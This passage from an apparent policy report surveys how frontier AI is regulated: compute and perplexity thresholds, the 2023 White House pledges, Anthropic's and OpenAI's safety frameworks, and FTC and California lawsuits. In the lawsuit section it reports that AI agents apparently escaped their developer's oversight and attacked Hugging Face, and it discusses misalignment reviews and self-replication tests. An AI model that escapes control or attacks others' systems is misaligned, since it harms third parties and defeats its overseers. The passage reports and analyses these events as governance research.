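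Kumar and Manning also considered a relative limit, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected this limit to add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model that was still just as dangerous could stop being covered because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

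How the compute limit should change depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the limit must fall as training becomes more efficient, and the law will cover more companies. If it is meant to supervise only the few developers at the frontier, the limit can rise with the largest training runs. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the limit, but its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public safety, which favours lowering it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU's limit as still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in September 2026.

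### Compute used after pretraining

Developers now get more of a model's ability from later stages of training. In its article, Epoch AI describes how they train models to reason, have them learn from a stronger model's output, or create synthetic training data, and argues that regulatory frameworks often fail to count this work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing alone can't show that they caused it.

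Lawmakers can deal with part of this problem by counting compute from more stages of development. A recital of the AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial data and for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The regulator still has to find out how much compute each stage used, and the developer keeps those records.

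Compute used while a model is answering a question is harder to include. A model may write a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's illustrative example, an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model must answer in one attempt, but might take only 10²⁴ if it can use much more compute for each answer. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts this compute, and a developer cannot know at the time of training how much of it customers will pay for.

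Open models create another gap, because somebody could download a model trained with slightly less compute than the limit and continue training it until the total passed the limit. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimum requirements for releasing models up to one or two orders of magnitude below the limit. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, that could have meant some duties for open models trained with 10²⁴ operations or more, including many from companies much smaller than Meta.

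### Revenue, capability tests and perplexity

California's SB 53 places its most demanding duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A State Assembly committee added the revenue threshold, initially $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

Revenue is easy to check, and a company that takes in $500 million a year can afford a safety team. But a laboratory with billions from investors could train a frontier model before selling anything. Legislators conceded in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks. Revenue is therefore a good basis for deciding who should pay for a yearly audit, but it doesn't reliably identify the models that need testing.

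Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute does. If a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it hardly matters how many operations were used to train it. But test results come only after training, and a law that applied only to models with dangerous results would first have to require someone to run the tests. The developer would also have a reason to test badly, because weak prompting or a small budget can make a capable model look harmless.

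Benchmarks also go out of date when most models reach the top scores. Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining many benchmarks on a single scale, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. A legislator could set a limit on such a scale and keep it as the individual benchmarks changed. A general score might still miss a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into computers.

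*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raises two more practical obstacles, the cost of testing and access to data. Both are easier to overcome if the regulator has to examine only a few dozen models. This is the best remaining argument for a compute limit. The regulator can use the limit to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise recommends that regulators keep updating compute limits and use other measures alongside them.

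The newest candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on a text and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

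Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use perplexity in shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures in such standards. He also quoted a member of METR's staff who considered it much better than compute alone, because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. An algorithm that does the same work with a sixth of the operations reduces a model's training compute but does not change its perplexity.

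Kaplan answered with Anthropic's figures and several objections. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Developers could also game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to, among other things, keep the test text secret so that nobody could train on it, and find a way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki proposed perplexity for limits that companies would adopt themselves, and it would need a lot of work before a court could use it to decide whether a law applied.

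In November 2026 California's government published recommendations that would make the choice of measure less important. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers could not avoid these standards by staying under a threshold. But small companies might not be able to afford the testing, so legislators would probably still need a threshold for the most expensive duties.

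## What companies promised, and what they did

While legislators were arguing about which developers to regulate, seven companies went to the White House on 21 July 2023 and promised to test their models, guard them against theft and report on them publicly. Before the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release or to train further. How much these promises were worth depended on what the companies did afterwards and how much of it outsiders could check.

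### A bridge to regulation

The pledges grew out of a May meeting between Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Diamond (2023) reported in CNN's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems and other safety commitments* that negotiations continued until July and that the White House also consulted safety and ethics experts from outside the industry. Officials chose voluntary pledges partly because they feared regulation would move too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023).

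The administration presented the pledges as temporary. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". He thought technology companies had made a mistake a decade earlier by fighting off regulation. He also expected outside testing under the pledges to prepare the way for government oversight.

White House officials admitted to Diamond that they had no way to enforce the pledges. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever" the government had and added that legislation was needed. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's internet safety organisation, thought the history of social media showed that companies offer "a lot of lip service" and then put profits first.

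Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced this second round and again described the pledges as a bridge to government action. Apple signed in July 2024.

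The first group included most of the companies that could build a frontier model at the time. The second group was more mixed and included Nvidia, best known for its chips, and Scale AI, best known for preparing training data.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises in three pages. Each company undertook to:

1. test its models for dangers, using both its own staff and outside experts, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
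2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to show that audio or images are AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on major new models, covering their abilities, limitations and safety tests;
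7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use its most advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. A promise to run a reward scheme for reported flaws is clearly either kept or broken, but almost any company could argue that it was helping with society's greatest problems. The fifth commitment did not cover text, the main output of the most powerful systems at the time.

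Like Biden's later reporting order, the pledges didn't specify how dangerous a model had to be before a company must hold it back. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* observed that the pledges required companies to report risks such as bias but not to eliminate them, and that they partly formalised existing practice. Most of the companies already tested their own models. According to Diamond, the main new commitment was that all seven would let outside experts test their models before release.

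### Which models the pledges covered, and for how long

Commitments that referred to particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover any model that people were using in July 2023, or any later model that only equalled GPT-4. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) pointed out this limit in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security.

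The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant the frontier as of July 2023, the pledges would cover more and more models as the industry overtook GPT-4. If the frontier moved with each new release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have a model covered by the pledges. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under that version, IBM's next flagship would be covered even if it was much weaker than GPT-4.

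The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, but they remained free to publish them after considering the security risks. Scharre called this "a gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2, an open model, in the week of the announcement, and somebody posted a version with no safeguards within a day of its release.

The companies intended the pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause meant the pledges did not depend on who was president, so they remained in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. But nobody specified which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they were similar enough. The wording would support a company that now argued that the EU's duties on testing and reporting have replaced several of its promises, but it would also support a critic who answered that an American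 pledge lasts until there is an American law.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the July pledges, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development and deployment of frontier AI. This gave them a way to keep their promise to join a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members can compare testing methods and warn each other about dangerous abilities or new ways around safeguards. The Forum also publishes technical reports, some on putting company safety policies into practice.

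The forum is useful mainly for problems that all its members want to solve. If one company discovers a trick that makes chatbots give instructions for a nerve agent, its rivals benefit from knowing, and it loses little by telling them. It would lose more by delaying a profitable model, and the forum has no legal power to inspect a model, stop a release or fine a member. It also has no power over developers that don't join. Competition law further limits agreements between rivals to keep products off the market.

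### What sixteen companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The three indicators for the promise to protect model weights, for example, were whether the company stored the weights securely, had a programme for detecting insider threats and limited access to staff who needed it.

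The researchers then looked for evidence that the 16 companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They started with the main documents on each company's models and policies, then used an AI search engine to find others. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring involved a lot of judgement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

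The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
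| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made neither got the points automatically, and the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
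| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed risk |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last figure comes from the paper's summary, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which the researchers gave full marks in their tables but listed in their text among the companies that scored zero. Protecting model weights is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure.

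The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. This is weak evidence that membership improved their behaviour, because the members were also the largest developers of frontier models, with the most safety staff and the most to publish. Several of the other signatories mostly did not develop models, so they had little reason to write about protecting model weights.

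### What the scores can and cannot prove

As in the Stanford scoring of the draft AI Act, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from promising public reports, the companies had not committed to publishing what they did. The low score for protecting model weights is hard to interpret, because a company might run an excellent programme against insider threats without disclosing it, since a detailed description could help a thief. The low score for rewarding reports of flaws is more informative, because a reward scheme works only if people know it exists.

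The scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A point for outside testing doesn't show whether the testers had two days or two months.

The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that refused to sign. OpenAI had already brought in outside testers for GPT-4, so some of its points may reflect practices it would have continued anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the commitments suited their existing business practices. They recommend that companies report what they have done, and in particular what they have changed, within six months of making a pledge.

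A simpler survey by MIT Technology Review in 2024 had broadly similar results. The magazine asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reports and outside reporting of flaws. The companies had done more where the work also improved their products than where it gave outsiders information or access.

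### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework covers what the company must do when a test goes badly, which the White House pledges left out. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, with advice from ARC Evals, the research group now called METR.

Anthropic modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to the danger. A model would reach level 3 if, compared with search engines and textbooks, it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal an early ability to copy itself and survive without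 human help.

Anthropic could not keep a model out of level 3 by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The company assessed what the model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training, because someone who stole the model could probably remove the refusals for that amount.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so an algorithm that doubles efficiency counts as twice the computing power. The company also aimed to set its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger began.

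If the danger began at 60 units, the test should trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic might test a model at 9.9 units, find nothing, and test again at 39.6. It would then find the warning signs before the model reached 60, because the sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests.

If a test signaled danger, Anthropic had to have level 3 security in place before it continued training. At that level, criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Without such security, the company had to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, the company could not resume training until the security was ready and it had defined the next safety level. If the model had already passed the limit, the company had to lock down the weights at once, and executives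 would consider deleting them.

Release also required that world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get seriously useful help with a catastrophic attack.

Only Anthropic's board could change the policy, and it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The policy also included an exception for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

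### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, once without safeguards and once with them. It would rate a model medium if the model helped trained biologists make a known biological weapon, and high if it gave the same help to someone who had taken only an introductory university course. OpenAI could release the medium-rated model, but could release the high-rated one only after safeguards had lowered its rating to medium. Limiting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard.

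| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Safety levels for the model as a whole | Four ratings for each kind of danger |
| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough |
| Required safeguards | Stronger security, then successful expert testing before release | Stronger security, and enough other safeguards to lower the rating |
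| Stated response | Pause training until the security is ready | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", both rated with safeguards |
| Who may change the rules | The board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, unless the board reverses it |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chose, made the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but not block decisions. The board could reverse them. It had dismissed Altman a month earlier and taken him back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone, so a future board might have hesitated to overrule him about a product launch.

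Both frameworks were much more specific than the White House pledges, so an outsider could tell in advance what each company was supposed to do. But each company wrote its own tests, ran them, judged the results and could rewrite the rules. OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, at intervals set by its own advisory group or when its leadership or board requested them.

### How the rules worked in practice

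Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the rules (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from danger. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer matters more than the three-day delay, because the whole testing schedule was built around the buffer.

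Anthropic's rules affected its products. It developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet the level 3 standard, and it switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. But in the same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and insiders under pressure from a state. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for this, but the change also shows how easily a company can change its own standard shortly before having to meet it.

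Other developers copied the approach. OpenAI acknowledged the earlier responsible scaling policies in its own framework, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks were also a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed, whatever its competitors did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put it. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we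 cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In a post that accompanied the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models came out before such studies were finished.
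- Governments had moved slowly, and the US government now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company probably could not meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it preferred to change the policy openly rather than define the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said that such loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

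Anthropic still promises to delay in two limited cases. If it has a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The policy does not require a pause in a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation that worries most people. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit.

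The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals against which it will grade itself. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

News coverage focused on the dropped pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

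The charge that Anthropic broke a commitment is only partly fair. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and the 2023 version required that any change be approved by the board and published. But people who had trusted Anthropic to stop at a certain point no longer could, and it matters little to them whether the company broke the promise or withdrew it.

The argument about competitors explains well what a pause by one company would achieve. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to have been surprised, because the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its pledge made an exception for reckless competitors only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it dropped the pledge. A promise to stop is easy to keep until rivals are close behind, and that is also when the public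 most needs the company to keep it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the latest grades

OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. The 2023 version barred the release of any model rated above medium risk after safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model with "High" capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It requires such safeguards during development as well for a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of dangers and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully.

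According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

The reviewers reached this view while preparing the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI was down from a C+ the previous winter, and Meta was up from a D. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+. No company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety".

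These grades are expert opinions from an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use, because they combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. They are hard to compare with the scores for the White House pledges because they depend partly on whether what a company does is good enough. Meta met two-thirds of the indicators that Wang and colleagues used for those scores, mostly by showing that it did something at all.

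### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Wang and colleagues could use only what companies chose to publish. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, outside reviewers can read a risk report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of it. The policy requires this only when a report covers models that could dramatically speed up research and its public version omits important information. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to work towards regular reviews. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice.

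On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

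When Anthropic announced the policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models did not yet require an outside review, but that it was already running pilots.

METR helped Anthropic design the original policy in 2023, so it is not a complete outsider. That makes its criticism more credible, because a friendly reviewer could easily have been lenient. Anthropic also deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to people who were free to criticise it. But METR can only give an opinion. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the company's own risk assessment is good enough. The reassurance METR did offer will also weaken as Anthropic trains more capable models.

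## How company promises became legally enforceable in the United States

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report but could not make Anthropic change anything. Public authorities, however, can sue a company under consumer-protection law for misleading the public about its safety practices. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has also been able to sue a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework.

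### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone.

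The separate test for unfairness doesn't depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a company that signed the White House pledges tells hospitals that outside experts tested its model before release, when nobody outside the company had seen it. The claim is specific, false and important to a hospital, so the FTC would have a good case. The FTC would struggle to enforce the promise to work towards sharing information about risks, because almost any effort would satisfy it.

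Materiality is harder to show for promises about catastrophic risk. The FTC presumes that claims about safety matter to consumers, but most of its cases concern dangers to the buyer. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how well the developer protects its model weights from foreign spies, even if that security matters to the public.

Section 5 also doesn't oblige a company to make promises or to keep them forever. A company that openly withdraws a promise is not deceiving anyone about what it will do next.

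The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order that controls the company's future conduct, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. It paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

### The FTC's inquiries into AI developers

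In July 2023, about a week before the White House pledges, newspapers reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for documents. The agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy, data security and harm to consumers, including damage to people's reputations from ChatGPT's false statements about them. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details in March.

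Such a demand compels a company to answer but doesn't accuse it of anything. The inquiry into OpenAI showed that the agency thought its existing powers covered chatbots, but the FTC has announced no finding against the company from it.

The FTC began a wider investigation in the summer of 2026. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands went out on 14 October and ran to more than 50 pages each. They covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials could matter a great deal because the FTC needs a company's public statements to compare with its conduct.

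On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had already warned prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Section 5 is broad enough to give officials a lot of choice about whom to pursue, though naming only Anthropic does not prove that the FTC singled it out.

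Anthropic also said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. So far, the FTC has only collected evidence and has not publicly accused either company of deception in this investigation.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

States have their own consumer-protection laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. They can ask a court to stop the practice or to order the business to return what they lost, but they cannot claim damages. The attorney general does not have to show a loss and can seek a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

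Four nonprofit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, used this law on 12 November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

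- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, and broken promises are not the main issue in the case. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

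The quotations help to show that the companies knew about the danger, but not that any law forbids the research. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that harm a whole community. Hacking fits that argument better than developing superintelligence does, because it has identifiable victims. If the plaintiffs win mainly because of the warnings, companies will have a reason to stop publishing them. No court had ruled on the case when Bot Mutiny reported it on 13 November.

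California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days after the nonprofits did (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office had been investigating the attack on Hugging Face and had served a subpoena on the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

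Bonta's case depends much more on what OpenAI promised. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, however, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

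If Bonta can prove these facts, he will have a specific assurance and conduct that contradicted it, which is the usual basis of a deception case. OpenAI could argue that its statements were true in general and that one failure does not make them false. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any assurance, so it could succeed even if the deception claim fails.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's September filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If this account is right, the pause came while the lawsuit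 was still undecided and was longer than any that a company safety framework is known to have caused.

### From Wiener's outline to the veto of SB 1047

Consumer-protection law does not require a company to promise anything. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted California to require safety measures whether or not a company had promised them. On 13 September 2023, five days after Blumenthal and Hawley published their federal framework, he put forward SB 294, an outline for a later bill. It proposed safety testing for frontier models, protection against theft, legal liability for developers that failed to take precautions, and a public computing cluster for researchers.

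The full bill, SB 1047, followed in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown duty covered only models that companies directly controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers.

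Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. It would also have had to publish its protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

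The bill's most important difference from a company policy was its standard of reasonable care. A developer could have followed its own protocol fully and still broken the law if a court found that the protocol fell short of that standard.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection resembles the French, German and Italian case for regulating applications.

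Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do, and asked a group of experts for advice.

His objection to regulating models by size does not explain his later decision very well. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The larger change was in what the bill required those companies to do.

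### What SB 53 requires

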